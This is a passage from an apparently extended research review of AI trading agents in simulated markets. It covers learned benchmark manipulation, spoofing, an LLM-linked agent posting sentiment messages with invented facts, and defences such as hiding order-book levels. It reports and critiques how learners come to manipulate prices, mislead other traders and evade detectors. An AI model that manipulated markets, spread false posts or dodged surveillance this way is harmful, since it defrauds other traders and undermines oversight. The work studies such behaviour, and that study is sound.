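For example, suppose the manipulator loses 300 on its trades, the background traders gain 200, and the contract pays the manipulator an extra 1,000 at the outside party's expense. The manipulator is 700 better off, but the combined result for everyone is a loss of 100, because some units ended up with traders who valued them less. The simulation leaves out the outside party, so total gains appear to have risen by 900.

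The manipulator in this experiment only chose a shift from a short list, so it didn't learn. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies trained by deep reinforcement learning. They report the same pattern, in which the manipulator trades worse, background traders gain, and outside parties probably lose.

This strategy would not look like spoofing, because the manipulator would trade at every price it offers. A detector like Byrd's, trained on one program's sequence of fake orders and cancellations, would have no basis for flagging it. Restricting the manipulator's actions wouldn't help much either, because the strategy requires only an ordinary order at a poor price.

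However, the builder supplied the incentive by including the contract's payoff in the program's goal. The program only had to learn how to move the price in the direction that increased its reward. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about whether a program would discover this strategy unprompted. Still, a firm could create the same incentive by accident if it rewarded a program for the combined profit on its trades and on contracts the firm already held. Rewarding the program for its trading profit alone would remove the incentive to take these losses.

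### A program that also writes posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learner a way to influence others without using the order book. The learner traded in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders. It chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the mood of a social media post on a scale from −1 to 1. A small Llama language model from Meta then wrote the post.

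The learner's reward depended only on the value of its portfolio, and its inputs did not explain what the second control did. Byrd's software turned the number into words such as "extremely negative" and put them in a prompt along with recent orders. The language model wrote posts from that prompt, sometimes with invented facts. One post accused other traders of a pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

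One other program read the posts. About once a minute, it sampled recent posts, classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing sentiment. Byrd included this program because the experiment needed a trader the learner could manipulate. It used a fixed rule, so it couldn't learn to stop relying on a source.

Byrd tested the shares of eight companies and one fund on five trading days, first with each program alone, then with both in the same market, and finally with the learner's posts in the reader's feed. The figures are average profits in dollars across all nine assets.

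| Arrangement | Learner | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Each program alone | 518 | 11 |
| Both, learner doesn't post | 533 | −17 |
| Both, learner posts | 803 | −20 |

The posts coincided with a 50 percent rise in the learner's profit, and its profit rose for seven of the nine assets. Byrd concludes that the learner used the posts to steer the reader into trades that helped the learner.

The reader's results don't fit that explanation very well. Its average loss grew by about 2.50 dollars while the learner's profit grew by 270, so the learner can't have taken more than a small part of its gain directly from the reader. The reader's trades might have moved the price and let the learner sell to the recorded orders at better prices. Those orders came from real traders who couldn't react to anything in the simulation, so most of the gain may have come from them.

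The difference of 270 dollars could also be due to chance. With both programs in the market, Byrd ran 180 trials without the learner's posts and 180 with them, and results for the same asset often varied by thousands of dollars. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 200 dollars, which is too large to rule out chance. Comparing matched trials on the same asset and day might give a clearer answer, but Byrd reports no significance test.

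Byrd also tested the posts only on the hour of trading that the learner had trained on. Without posts, the learner averaged 518 dollars on that hour but only 20 dollars on a later part of the same day, though that test was half as long. Much of what it learned was evidently specific to the training hour, and its use of the posts may have been too.

A version with moods chosen at random would be a good control, because random posts might also disrupt the reader's trading and change the learner's profit. If the learner earned clearly more when it controlled the mood, and its posts turned positive before it sold, that would be much better evidence of a learned pump and dump. The experiment as run shows that a builder can connect a profit-seeking program to a language model in a way that leaves room for this behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that the program learned it.

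### Means, incentive and discovery

A learner can learn to manipulate only if it can influence others and profit from doing so. Builders can provide either condition without noticing. Waiting orders are a normal part of trading, and Byrd's spoofing learner used them to mislead traders who were already in the market. In the benchmark experiments, ordinary orders were enough because the contract made manipulation profitable. A builder who reviewed only the permitted actions would miss the problem in the benchmark experiments, and reviewing only the reward could miss the spoofing.

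A program may not learn to manipulate prices even when its allowed actions make manipulation possible and profitable. The gain also has to be large enough to detect in training. In Byrd's market, spoofing earned roughly a hundred times as much as honest trading, and the program learned to do it in ten days of training. By contrast, Tsaknaki and colleagues' program made no reliable profit at the highest volatility, although a profitable round trip was available.

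The type of learner may matter less when the opportunity is that large. Zhou and colleagues replaced their large trader's neural network with a simpler kind that had no memory, and got the same cycle of buying and selling. That supports the sceptics' view that the manipulation comes from the rules of the market. But it also means that choosing a simple learner should reassure a builder less, since a simple learner was enough in Byrd's market as well. Goldstein's study provides the contrary evidence, because its basic Q-learning programs didn't push prices as the planning ones did.

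The sceptics are right that Byrd's learner could spoof only because he let it place, move and cancel orders in a market where others watch the order book. But an ordinary trading firm would provide much the same setup. *Learning Not to Spoof* is therefore better evidence for the first view than *Learning Unfair Trading*, in which spoofing was one of the actions the learner could choose.

Byrd's method also suggests a check that builders could make before training. He wrote a manipulative strategy by hand, limited it to the learner's observations and actions, and compared its earnings with those of an honest one. If the manipulative strategy earns far more, the builder has good reason to expect a learner to find it. If it doesn't, the check is less informative, because the learner may find a manipulation the builder didn't think to write.

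## Whether learned traders live off noise traders

A learned trader can earn steadily without manipulating anybody, but its profit still comes from other traders. Trading only moves cash and shares between traders, so gains and losses in a closed market add up to zero if nobody starts with shares and everyone's holdings are valued at the same closing price. In Kyle's model, the insider's entire profit comes from the noise traders. In a simulation, researchers can check whether learned traders also profit at noise traders' expense, because they know every trader's type and can see who lost money.

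### Networks evolved among fixed traders

Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, filled a simulated market with six types of trader that follow fixed rules, and added small neural networks that evolved to make a profit. Two of the six types trade at random, one with limit orders near the last price and the other with market orders. The others are market makers, momentum traders (a kind of trend follower), mean-reverting traders and fundamental-value traders. Mean-reverting traders sell when the price is above its recent average and buy when it is below. Fundamental-value traders do the same relative to a price they never revise.

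The exchange collects all the orders sent during each step and matches them together at the end, so a faster trader has no advantage. Each network receives the latest changes in six numbers: the price, the total waiting buy orders, the total waiting sell orders, and its own cash, shares and profit. It then chooses whether to buy or sell, how many shares, and at what price. Each network has two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and 383 adjustable parameters.

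Every generation had 24 markets of 500 steps, each with 2 to 10 networks and a random mix of the fixed types. Dewhurst and colleagues then drew 17 networks at random, ranked them by profit and kept one. The most profitable had a one-in-two chance of surviving, the next one in four, and so on. Sixteen slightly altered copies of the survivor replaced the other 16. The researchers did 100 runs of 100 generations each, a total of 240,000 markets.

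The networks started random and unprofitable. Their wealth rose quickly for about 10 generations, then more slowly, and levelled off around generation 40. Each generation replaced only about one network in nine, so 10 generations were barely enough to replace the whole population once. Profits must therefore have been easy to find in this market, as they were for Byrd's spoofing learner.

Those profits came from rule-following traders as well as noise traders. Fundamental-value traders earned the most at the start, when, according to Dewhurst and colleagues, they could collectively set the price, but they ended as the second-worst type. Mean-reverting traders also lost heavily. Momentum traders held out best and were the only fixed type that still made money over several consecutive later generations. Following a sensible rule therefore didn't protect traders from losses, and two of the rules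 did worse than some of the random trading.

### Exploitation or manipulation

Prices also behaved differently once the networks dominated. Dewhurst and colleagues measured how far prices spread out over time by fitting

average squared deviation ∝ t^γ

For a random walk, the exponent γ is 1, and doubling the time doubles the squared deviation. The exponent started at 1 or below, rose to about 1.8 by generation 10, and stayed there. At 1.8, doubling the time multiplies the squared deviation by about 3.5. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.74 between price changes over consecutive periods of equal length, so prices had begun to trend strongly.

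Only the networks evolved, so they must have caused these trends. The trends may also explain which traders lost money, because a trader that sells when the price is above a fixed value keeps losing as the price climbs further, while a trend follower does comparatively well. Dewhurst and colleagues suggest that evolution among traders may partly explain similar price behaviour in real markets. But an exponent of 1.8 is hard to reconcile with real price changes, which are almost uncorrelated from one to the next.

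The study did not test for manipulation. The networks may have exploited the fixed traders' predictable orders and caused the trends as a side effect, or they may have pushed the price in one direction to profit from the move.

The pattern of losses is evidence against an ordinary pump and dump, in which trend followers lose money. Here they did better than the other fixed types of trader. They also followed trends poorly. In the code that Dewhurst and colleagues published, a momentum trader that sees the price rise places its buy order 0.05 below the latest price, so it buys only if the price dips. A manipulator could sell to it, but its order wouldn't push the price higher.

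It seems more plausible that networks would push up the price of shares they still hold after the last step. The paper doesn't explain how it values those shares. If it uses the market price, a network could raise the price and record the kind of unrealized gain that Mizuta's scoring ruled out. Each surviving network leaves 16 near-copies of itself, so several related networks could end up in the same market and raise the price together. The traders who sold to them would show matching unrealized losses.

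Three checks would help to distinguish exploitation from manipulation:

- Run the evolved networks again, but fill their orders at the price the auction would have reached without them. Profit from exploitation would mostly survive, and profit from pushing the price would not.
- Make every network sell its shares and buy back any it has sold short before the last step. This would remove paper gains that depend on a raised closing price.
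- Look at the order of each network's trades, and at whether it bought before the price rose or after.

The choice of closing price also affects which traders appear to have lost money. Suppose a fundamental-value trader values a share at 100 and sells it for 101, and the price ends at 110. The trader has lost 9 at the market price but gained 1 at its own valuation. The simulated share never pays a dividend or any final amount, so the market provides no way to tell which figure is right.

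### The currency backtest

Dewhurst and colleagues also tried the networks on real dollar-euro and dollar-pound exchange rates. They ran the best network from generation 10 of each of the 100 repetitions on data from 2010 to 2015, then tested the five most profitable on data from 2016 to mid-2019. Each trading episode covered the first million seconds of a month in one currency pair. The five networks made about 0.267 dollars per episode on average, clearly above zero.

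Most of that success seems to come from selecting the best five of the 100 evolved networks. The full 100 performed much like 20 random networks that had never evolved. Dewhurst and colleagues estimated a 92 percent probability that average profit was above zero for the evolved networks and 79 percent for the random ones. They used six years of real financial data to choose the final five, though they describe the networks as never having been exposed to such data. Choosing the best five of 100 random networks in the same way would have shown whether evolution contributed anything.

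The similarity to random networks also makes it unlikely that the networks had learned a general skill at trading. They lost most of their advantage on recorded prices, where they could not push the price or profit from the simulated traders' habits. That loss fits either exploitation or manipulation.

The test left out trading costs. Dewhurst and colleagues argue that constant costs matter less as a position grows. That is true of a fixed fee, but a trader pays the spread on every unit. They rescaled prices to start each month at 100 and stopped a network if it held 150 contracts. If profits are on the same scale, a cost of 0.0018 dollars per contract, less than 0.002% of the price, would wipe out the 0.267-dollar profit of a network that built up to that limit.

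The networks also had no real information about waiting orders, because Dewhurst and colleagues lacked order-book data. For each real price change, they instead gave the networks the average movement in waiting orders that accompanied similar price changes in their simulator. These inputs therefore added no information beyond the price change itself.

Using average prices over ten-second intervals creates a further problem. If a price rises near the end of one interval, much of the rise appears only in the next interval's average. Successive changes in the averages therefore correlate at about 0.25, even if the price moves completely at random. If the backtest filled orders at those averages, as it seems to have done, a simple trend follower could make money that no real trader could earn. The effect would be the same in both periods, so a network that profited from it in the first would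 probably do so again in the second.

The networks traded under loss limits, but these probably don't explain the selected networks' profit. According to the paper's appendix, a perfect limit would give a strategy with zero average profit a positive one. That would be true of free insurance, but a rule that stops trading after a loss removes the chance to recover as well as the worst result. Suppose a trader wins or loses 1 on each of two fair coin tosses, and stops if the first is a loss. The trader ends with −1 half the time, and with 0 or 2 a quarter of the time each, so the average is still zero.

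### Simple traders that beat clever ones

The evolved networks outperformed every fixed rule in their own market, but more sophisticated traders don't always win. In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) ran 1.14 million simulated sessions with six trading programs. Three of them, ZIP, GDX and AA, adapt to the market using AI methods published between 1997 and 2008. The fourth is Gode and Sunder's zero-intelligence trader. The last two, Shaver and Giveaway, each take fewer than ten core lines of code. Shaver improves on the best waiting price by the smallest possible amount.

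Giveaway can profit by immediately accepting good prices that other traders have found. Every trader in these sessions has an assignment, such as buying one unit for no more than $1.20, and earns the difference between that limit and the price it pays. Giveaway always bids its limit, so it earns nothing if the trade takes place at its own bid. But if somebody is already offering to sell at $1.00, the trade takes place at $1.00 and Giveaway makes 20 cents.

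Cliff and Rollins compared the programs in pairs, with 20 buyers and 20 sellers in every session and every possible split between the two programs. The program with the higher average profit per trader won the session. They used an older simulator, which pauses the market while each program calculates, and a newer one, where programs run in parallel and a slow program can miss a trade. They also tested steady and shifting supply and demand. The table gives the share of sessions that Giveaway won in the two most different settings.

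| Opponent | Market pauses, steady conditions | Programs run in parallel, shifting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-intelligence trader | 53% | 68% |
| ZIP | 57% | 52% |
| GDX | 35% | 71% |
| AA | 39% | 46% |
| Shaver | 40% | 44% |

In the more realistic setting, Giveaway beat two of the three AI-based programs, though it beat ZIP only narrowly. It lost to AA and Shaver, so the results do not show that simpler programs are better in general. The zero-intelligence trader also beat GDX in that setting, winning about 54 percent of sessions. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (Rollins and Cliff, 2020) had already found that running the programs in parallel moved the zero-intelligence trader above GDX in the overall ranking.

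These results are consistent with the evolved networks' success, because profit means something different here. If a buyer with a limit of $1.20 trades with a seller whose limit is $0.80, any price in between benefits both. At $1.00 each makes 20 cents, and at $1.10 the seller makes 30 cents and the buyer 10. The programs compete for shares of a gain that the trade creates, so one can win a session without anyone losing money. They also can't build up a position and sell it later, which rules out a pump and dump. A count of sessions won doesn't show how much more the winner earned.

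The results challenge the assumption that the more intelligent program will live off the less intelligent one. Speed and the mix of opponents can matter more. A newer program, described in *Automated Creation of a High-Performing Algorithmic Trader via Deep Learning* (2020), learned by imitating existing trading programs and came to outperform earlier ones, but in the older simulator, where slow calculation carries no penalty. Slowness didn't hurt the networks that Dewhurst and colleagues evolved either, because their exchange matched orders in batches.

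### Survival in a market that reallocates capital

The more recent *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a wider range of learners in one market with noise traders. It combines fixed rules, forecasting networks, reinforcement learners and language models. A noise trader acts about once a minute. Half the time it sends a market order in a random direction, and otherwise it places a limit order between 0.1 and 0.5 percent away from the mid price. The informed traders know the fundamental value.

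The table shows average returns for one simulated day, based on the news of 7 July 2025. The averages are over 128 runs with trading costs of 0.5 percent. A return of 1 means a trader doubled its capital.

| Type of trader | Number | Best return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting networks | 3 | 6.738 | −0.896 |
| Price rules | 3 | 0.034 | −0.849 |
| Reinforcement learners | 3 | −0.431 | −0.885 |
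| Informed traders | 5 | −0.544 | −0.915 |
| Language models | 4 | −0.560 | −0.746 |

Only three of the 18 traders made money. Two were forecasting networks, TimeMixer and Informer, which returned 6.738 and 4.333, and the third was a rule that buys when the price passes its recent high. The remaining forecasting network had similar inputs but lost about 90 percent, so using a neural network did not guarantee a profit. Every trader that knew the asset's fundamental value lost more than half its capital, which would be strange if the winners' profits came from ordinary trading.

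Learned traders probably do not live off noise traders. The returns of the 18 traders, a group that excludes noise traders, add up to −0.002, so the winners' gains match the losers' losses almost exactly. The total should have been positive if the group had profited from noise traders, and costs should have made it negative if the group had traded only among themselves.

The likely explanation is that Zou and colleagues move capital every five simulated minutes towards the strategies with better recent payoffs, while keeping the total the same. If so, the reported returns mostly measure how much capital each strategy received from the others, and TimeMixer finished with about 43 percent of the group's capital and Informer with about 30 percent.

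A small advantage can produce such a result. At each update, the simulation multiplies a strategy's share by e^(2V), where V is its payoff score, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. It then replaces 5 percent of the population with a random mix of strategies, which keeps any strategy from dying out. A strategy whose score stayed just under 0.03 above the average would increase its share between seven- and eightfold over the day's 96 updates.

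The rankings also depend on the period. Zou and colleagues report that language-model traders consistently ranked higher than others in longer simulations of rising and falling markets, although all four lost money on the single day. The experiment is evidence that a strategy's success depends on its competitors and on market conditions. It can't show whether the successful strategies made their money from noise traders, because the table of returns doesn't include noise traders.

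### When noise traders are harmed

A learner can profit from noise traders while making prices either more or less accurate. Suppose a burst of random buying lifts the price from its true value of 100 to 101. A learner that sells at 101 and buys back later near 100 makes a profit, brings the price back towards its true value, and saves the next random buyer some money. Now suppose the learner knows that noise traders tend to buy in the last hour. It could buy beforehand, push the price away from its true value to 101, and sell to them at the higher price.

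Gode and Sunder's auctions showed that random trading doesn't necessarily produce bad prices. But *Time Matters* (2021) notes that random, "zero-intelligence" traders trade less efficiently than humans in some markets, for example when every seller has the same minimum price. A learner has more room to profit by correcting prices in such a market.

A simple calculation shows when noise traders lose. Let F be the asset's true value, M the mid price, and h the extra amount a trader pays above the mid price when buying, or gives up below it when selling. Let s be +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. The average loss per unit is then

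h + average of s · (M − F)

A noise trader's profit or loss depends on the cost of trading and on whether the trader tends to buy when the asset is overpriced. For example, 200 noise trades at a cost of 0.02 each cost 4 in total. If the price is 1 above value, noise traders also lose 1 on each unit they buy and gain 1 on each unit they sell.

| Noise traders' orders | Loss from trading costs | Loss from mispricing | Total loss |
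|---|---|---|---|
| 100 purchases, 100 sales | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 120 purchases, 80 sales | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 80 purchases, 120 sales | 4 | −40 | −36 |

If noise traders make as many purchases as sales, the distortion costs them nothing as a group, because the sellers gain what the buyers lose, though individuals can still lose badly. If they mostly sell, they profit from the distortion, as the random traders in Byrd's spoofing experiment seem to have done.

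Noise traders lose more as a group when trading costs rise, or when they tend to buy while the price is distorted upward and sell while it is distorted downward. Market makers that learn to keep spreads wide harm them whether they are buying or selling, even if the mid price is accurate. A learner that anticipates their orders harms them by moving the price just before they trade. A learner that competes by offering better quotes can profit from noise traders while reducing their losses. If it cuts the cost of each trade from 0.02 to 0.01, the 100 purchases and 100 sales in the table cost noise traders 2 instead of 4, and the learner can keep part of that 2 as profit.

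People often use "noise trader" for small investors in general, which can obscure which of them manipulation harms most. An investor who buys because a price has been rising is a trend follower, and can lose money because they are likely to buy just when a manipulator has pushed the price above value. An investor who sells shares to pay for a house trades for reasons unrelated to the price, and is as likely to gain from the distortion as to lose from it, so the manipulation can be harmless to them on average.

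## Whether manipulation still pays once other traders adapt

Traders who keep losing money to a manipulator have a reason to change how they trade, but in most of the experiments they can't. Byrd's order-book readers followed a fixed rule and kept trusting the book however much they lost, and Dewhurst and colleagues evolved their networks among traders whose rules never changed. A learner may earn far more in such a market than it could for long against traders who respond to their losses.

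The simplest defence against spoofing is to stop reading the order book. But waiting orders also contain real information about what other traders think an asset is worth, and a trader who ignores them gives that up. Suppose reading an honest book is worth b a day, a spoofer costs each reader c on the days it is active, and it is active on a fraction q of days. Reading the book is then worth

b − q · c

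If b is 3 and c is 2, traders should keep reading the order book even if the spoofer is active every day, so the spoofer always has traders to mislead. If b is 2 and c is 3, they should stop once the spoofer is active on more than two days in three.

### A market where traders can choose to ignore the book

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated markets in which traders choose whether to read the order book. Each market has 28 or 65 traders, who arrive about 50 times per session to buy or sell one unit. Every trader has a noisy private estimate of the asset's value, which averages 100,000, and its own reasons for wanting to hold more or less of the asset.

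The traders have 11 strategies to choose from. Seven are zero-intelligence strategies that use nothing from the order book beyond the best quote, so a fake order behind the best bid can't directly mislead traders who use them. The other four are variants of a strategy that reads the order book, and they differ in how many recent trades they take into account.

A reader who wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price P will succeed as

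A / (A + R)

Here A is the number of recent bids at P or lower that traded, plus the number of offers to sell at P or lower. R is the number of recent bids at P or higher that failed to trade. The reader then picks the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose the asset is worth 110 to a reader. At a price of 100, A is 6 and R is 4, so the estimated chance of a trade is 60 percent and the expected gain is 6. At 104, A is 9 and R is 1, so the chance is 90 percent and the expected gain is 5.4. The reader therefore bids 100. If a spoofer's unfilled buy orders then add 6 to R at 100, the estimated chance there falls to 37.5 percent and the expected gain to 3.75. The figures at 104 don't change, so the reader bids 104 instead, and the price tends to rise.

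The spoofer in these markets keeps a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid. That is far larger than the rest of the book, which averages about 12 units per side in markets with 28 traders and about 30 in markets with 65. Wang and colleagues also let the spoofer react instantly to every change in the best bid, so nobody ever trades with its fake orders.

### Turning simulated payoffs into an equilibrium

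The traders don't learn during a session. Instead, Wang and colleagues searched for mixes of the 11 strategies that were approximate Nash equilibria. They simulated each mix thousands of times, recorded each strategy's average payoff, and checked whether a trader would gain by switching. If so, they added the better strategy to the mix and searched again, until they found a mix in which no trader would gain by switching.

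They couldn't test every mix, because there are about 470 million ways to divide 28 interchangeable traders among 11 strategies. They therefore approximated the market as a game with four players, which has only 1,001 possible mixes. To find one player's payoff, they simulated a single trader using that player's strategy, while the other 27 split into three groups of nine, each using the strategy of one of the other players. They did the same with five players for the 65-trader markets.

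The table gives the percentage of traders who read the book in each equilibrium. "Shocks" are changes in the asset's value, and "noise" is the error in traders' private estimates. Some markets have several equilibria.

| Shocks | Noise | 28 traders, no spoofer | 28 traders, spoofer | 65 traders, no spoofer | 65 traders, spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 88, 98 | 78 | 71, 73, 95 | 70, 70 |
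| Low | Medium | 100 | 91 | 79, 83 | 80 |
| Low | High | 100 | 87 | 94 | 74, 80 |
| Medium | Low | 0, 58 | 0 | 57 | 41, 50 |
| Medium | Medium | 0, 43, 62 | 0, 24, 34 | 56, 56 | 52 |
| Medium | High | 100 | 81 | 86 | 75, 76 |
| High | Low | 0, 0 | 0 | 37 | 0, 29 |
| High | Medium | 0 | 0 | 32, 37 | 0 |
| High | High | 87 | 97 | 89 | 71 |

Without a spoofer, 16 of the 18 markets had an equilibrium in which some traders read the order book, and 14 still had one when a spoofer was present. Spoofing usually made these traders less common, but in most markets the book was still worth reading even with a permanent fake order in it. Reading it helped traders with poor private estimates most, because they had little other information. Traders were more likely to stop reading the book altogether where private estimates were fairly good and large shocks quickly made old orders out of date.

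### Prices and gains from trade

To isolate the effect of the fake orders, Wang and colleagues first kept every trader's strategy fixed and ran each session with and without the spoofer, using the same random events. Prices rose in every market after the spoofer arrived, and rose more with 28 traders than with 65. Where most traders were readers, the rise tended to grow, because their higher bids seemed to confirm one another. The rise faded towards the end of the session, as traders got better estimates of the final value.

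In the 28-trader markets, readers as a group lost 184 on average and zero-intelligence traders gained 19. With 65 traders, readers lost 238 and zero-intelligence traders gained 40. The spoofer made no trades in these runs, so nobody received the difference. It was lost because some worthwhile trades didn't happen or happened between the wrong traders. The loss was under 1 percent of total gains from trade.

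The losses could be much larger once traders were free to change strategy. In equilibria where some traders still read the book, spoofing reduced total gains by at most about 2.3 percent, and in two noisy markets with 65 traders the gains rose slightly. In equilibria where nobody read it, total gains were 5 to 7 percent lower than in the same market with readers and no spoofer. So traders can lose more when they all ignore the book, which protects them from spoofing, than they would from the spoofing itself. Spoofing isn't responsible for all of that loss, though, since two of the 28-trader markets also had an equilibrium without readers when there was no spoofer.

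### Whether the spoofer still makes money

An early test of the spoofer's profit used traders who had not adapted to it. The spoofer bought one unit below the average value, spoofed for 1,000 steps and sold the unit above the average value. With 28 traders, it earned 206.1 on average when it spoofed and 201.8 when it waited without spoofing. With 65 traders, it earned 50.5 and 46.3. Most of its profit came from buying cheaply and waiting for the price to recover. A fee of about 4 per session would have cancelled the average gain from spoofing.

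Wang and colleagues answered this question better in a later experiment, which let this trader buy more than one unit and choose whether to spoof, while 64 other traders chose their own strategies in response. They ran it for three of the market types. With an ordinary order book, the trader always spoofed in every equilibrium they found. The trader's profit can be estimated by subtracting the other traders' gains from the total gains, using the midpoints of the published ranges.

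| Market | Readers, no spoofing | Readers, spoofing | Profit, no spoofing | Profit, spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shocks, high noise | 100% | 95% | 396 | 523 |
| Medium shocks and noise | 67% | 65–66% | 242 | 410–431 |
| High shocks, low noise | 59–67% | 69% | 279–331 | 394 |

Spoofing was therefore still profitable after the other traders had adapted, and the number of readers hardly changed. The profit estimates are rough, because each total has a margin of error of about 60 to 175, and the increase in the last market could be due to chance. In the first market, spoofing earned the spoofer about 130 and cost the other traders about 430.

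The choice of available strategies affects these results. With high shocks and low noise, 37 percent of traders read the order book in the original 65-trader market without a spoofer, compared with 59 to 67 percent in this experiment. This experiment added three zero-intelligence strategies and one trader that was always looking for bargains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a strategy they didn't include could overturn any of their equilibria. The most important omission was a trader that read the order book but adjusted for spoofing, which they went on to test.

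### Defences that keep some of the information

Wang and colleagues had the exchange hide the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the order book, which pushed the visible fake orders further from the current price. In the market with low shocks and high noise, hiding one level stopped the spoofing, and almost all traders still read the order book. The other traders recovered about a third of what spoofing had cost them. They didn't recover the rest because the hidden orders had been useful to them too.

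When shocks were high, hiding orders hurt the other traders more than it helped them. Hiding one level of the book led to two equilibria, one with constant spoofing and one with none, and in both the other traders earned less than they did with a spoofer and a fully visible book. When the exchange hid four levels, nobody read the book, and the other traders' gains fell by about 5 percent.

A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden levels by placing small orders at slightly better prices. This probing took several attempts per time step, and other traders accepted some of the orders. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk would outweigh the gains.

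Another defence is for each trader who reads the order book to ignore the second-best price level, where the fake orders sit. Traders lose little by doing this, because most of the useful information is in the best bid and ask. The table shows the traders' total gains with low shocks and high noise, when all of them read the book and remember the last five trades.

| Readers | Spoofer | Total gains |
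|---|---|---|
| Use every level | No | 42,096 |
| Use every level | Yes | 41,687 |
| Ignore the second level | Yes | 42,116 |

Ignoring the second level restored everything lost to spoofing. But the middle row of the table was still an equilibrium when traders could choose this defence, because no trader could gain by being the only one to use it. This is probably because traders misled by the fake demand kept prices high for everybody, so a trader who ignored it would often have bid too little to trade. Traders who experiment one at a time might therefore never adopt a defence that would help them all.

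The spoofer could also respond by moving its fake orders. Against traders who used every level of the order book, it earned less when it placed them further from the best bid. Wang and colleagues don't seem to have let it choose a new level in the equilibria where traders who read the book ignored the second level, so they tested how these traders adapt to spoofing but not how the spoofer then adapts to them.

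Detectors can also adapt. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that a spoofer can evade an improving detector by changing its orders, but doing so makes its fake orders less effective. A detector can therefore reduce the harm even if it never catches the spoofer.

### When every trader keeps adapting

At an equilibrium, no trader has a reason to change strategy, but traders may never reach one. Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied markets where all 60 traders keep adjusting their strategies. Each trader has a single setting between −1 and 1. A trader set to 0 places random orders like Gode and Sunder's traders, one set to 1 behaves like Giveaway, and one set to −1 behaves like Shaver. Each trader tries a few slightly different settings in turn, keeps the most profitable one, and then tries small changes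 to that.

When only one seller could adapt and everyone else played Giveaway, its setting ended between 0.86 and 0.93 in all five runs, close to the most profitable value. When all 60 traders adapted, the outcome depended on their starting settings. If all started at 0, the sellers settled between about 0.55 and 0.85 within 12 days of continuous trading. If they started at random settings, the buyers formed four clusters that lasted from about day 13 to day 22 and then broke up. Each trader made roughly 150,000 trades in those nine days, so a researcher could have run a long test and still wrongly concluded that the clusters were permanent.

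Cliff then ran six markets for 1,500 days each. In five, the traders eventually returned to combinations of settings they had used before, in one case after more than 1,000 days. In the sixth, they kept moving to new combinations.

Cliff describes the five returning markets as cyclic, but random drift could also bring traders back to old settings. *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races* (Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero, 2021) used a simpler version with one adapting buyer and one adapting seller. The two traders' settings drifted at random across a wide region where small changes made little difference to profit, and converged on a single pair only after leaving that region. A 1,500-day run with one adapting trader among fixed ones would show how much of the movement in Cliff's markets was a response to other traders.

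These markets contain no manipulator, so they are only indirect evidence of how long one could keep profiting. If traders' strategies change in bursts, a manipulator might earn steadily for months and then lose its victims within days, or find them again much later. Some traders may also never adapt. In Cliff's markets, traders with settings below 0 often kept them, although they could have earned more with other settings, because every small change looked worse. Total profit was lower in markets with more of these traders. Cliff notes that a better search method leaves fewer traders stuck, so a manipulator would probably have fewer lasting victims among well-designed programs.

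Competition can erode a trader's profits even if the traders it exploits never adapt. Alexandrov and colleagues also evolved 50 buying programs that could grow more complex over time, in a market where the sellers and the other 50 buyers followed a fixed random strategy. The evolving buyers' profits rose quickly for a few generations, then declined for the rest of the 40-generation run. Each program could win more trades by bidding slightly more than its rivals, until little profit was left. This was a single run, and the programs weren't manipulating anyone. But several spoofers competing to sell to the same misled traders might reduce one another's profits in the same way.

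Adaptation by other traders may do less to curb benchmark manipulation. In the experiment by Shearer and colleagues, the background traders had no reason to resist because they profited from the manipulator's bad trades. The people who lost money weren't trading in that market, so they couldn't adapt.

### A test of whether adaptation removes the profit

Wang and colleagues' traders choose from a fixed list of strategies, while Cliff's adapting traders and those of Alexandrov and colleagues face no manipulator. A more direct experiment would train a spoofer and a population of order-book readers together, then compare the spoofer's profit with what the same trader earns under the same random events when it can't place fake orders. If adaptation removes the profit from spoofing, the difference should fall to zero or below.

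A difference of zero on one day wouldn't be enough, because the spoofer might have failed to keep up with the readers. The researchers should also hold the readers' strategies fixed, train several new spoofers against them from scratch, and check that none profits from fake orders. They should repeat this at many points over a long run, since Cliff's markets sometimes changed after months of stability. They would need to check that the readers still used the order book, too. If the readers had stopped using it, spoofing would no longer pay, but the market might have lost more from that change than it ever lost to the spoofer.

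A spoofer that earns a lot before the traders who read the order book adapt, and nothing afterwards, has still made money and could move to another market. The researchers should therefore count its profit from the first day and regularly replace some of the experienced order-book readers with untrained ones.

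## Whether the findings carry over to real markets

Manipulation in a simulator matters outside it only if an AI trader could learn the same strategy in a real market and profit from it. The trader's training must include the effects of its own orders, and those effects must be distinguishable from ordinary price movements. Other traders must react roughly as the simulated ones did. The gain must also exceed the cost of fees, unwanted trades and penalties.

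In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, the Oxford researchers Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas proposed a way to calculate from real order-book records whether a market-making algorithm would learn to spoof. García Arenas extended the method in his doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), and applied it to six Nasdaq shares. He concluded that a learning program would manipulate the order book in all six if it tolerated enough inventory risk.

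### A market maker that can tilt the order book

The market maker in this model acts at fixed intervals, such as once a second. It can place a small or large limit order at the best price on either side, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Its limit orders expire before the next decision. It observes only its own holding and the tilt of the order book:

tilt = (B − A) / (B + A)

B and A are the numbers of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. The book is buy-heavy if the tilt is above 1/3, which means the bid has more than twice as many shares as the ask. It is sell-heavy if the ask has more than twice as many shares as the bid, and neutral otherwise.

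The reward at each step is

change in wealth − α · q²

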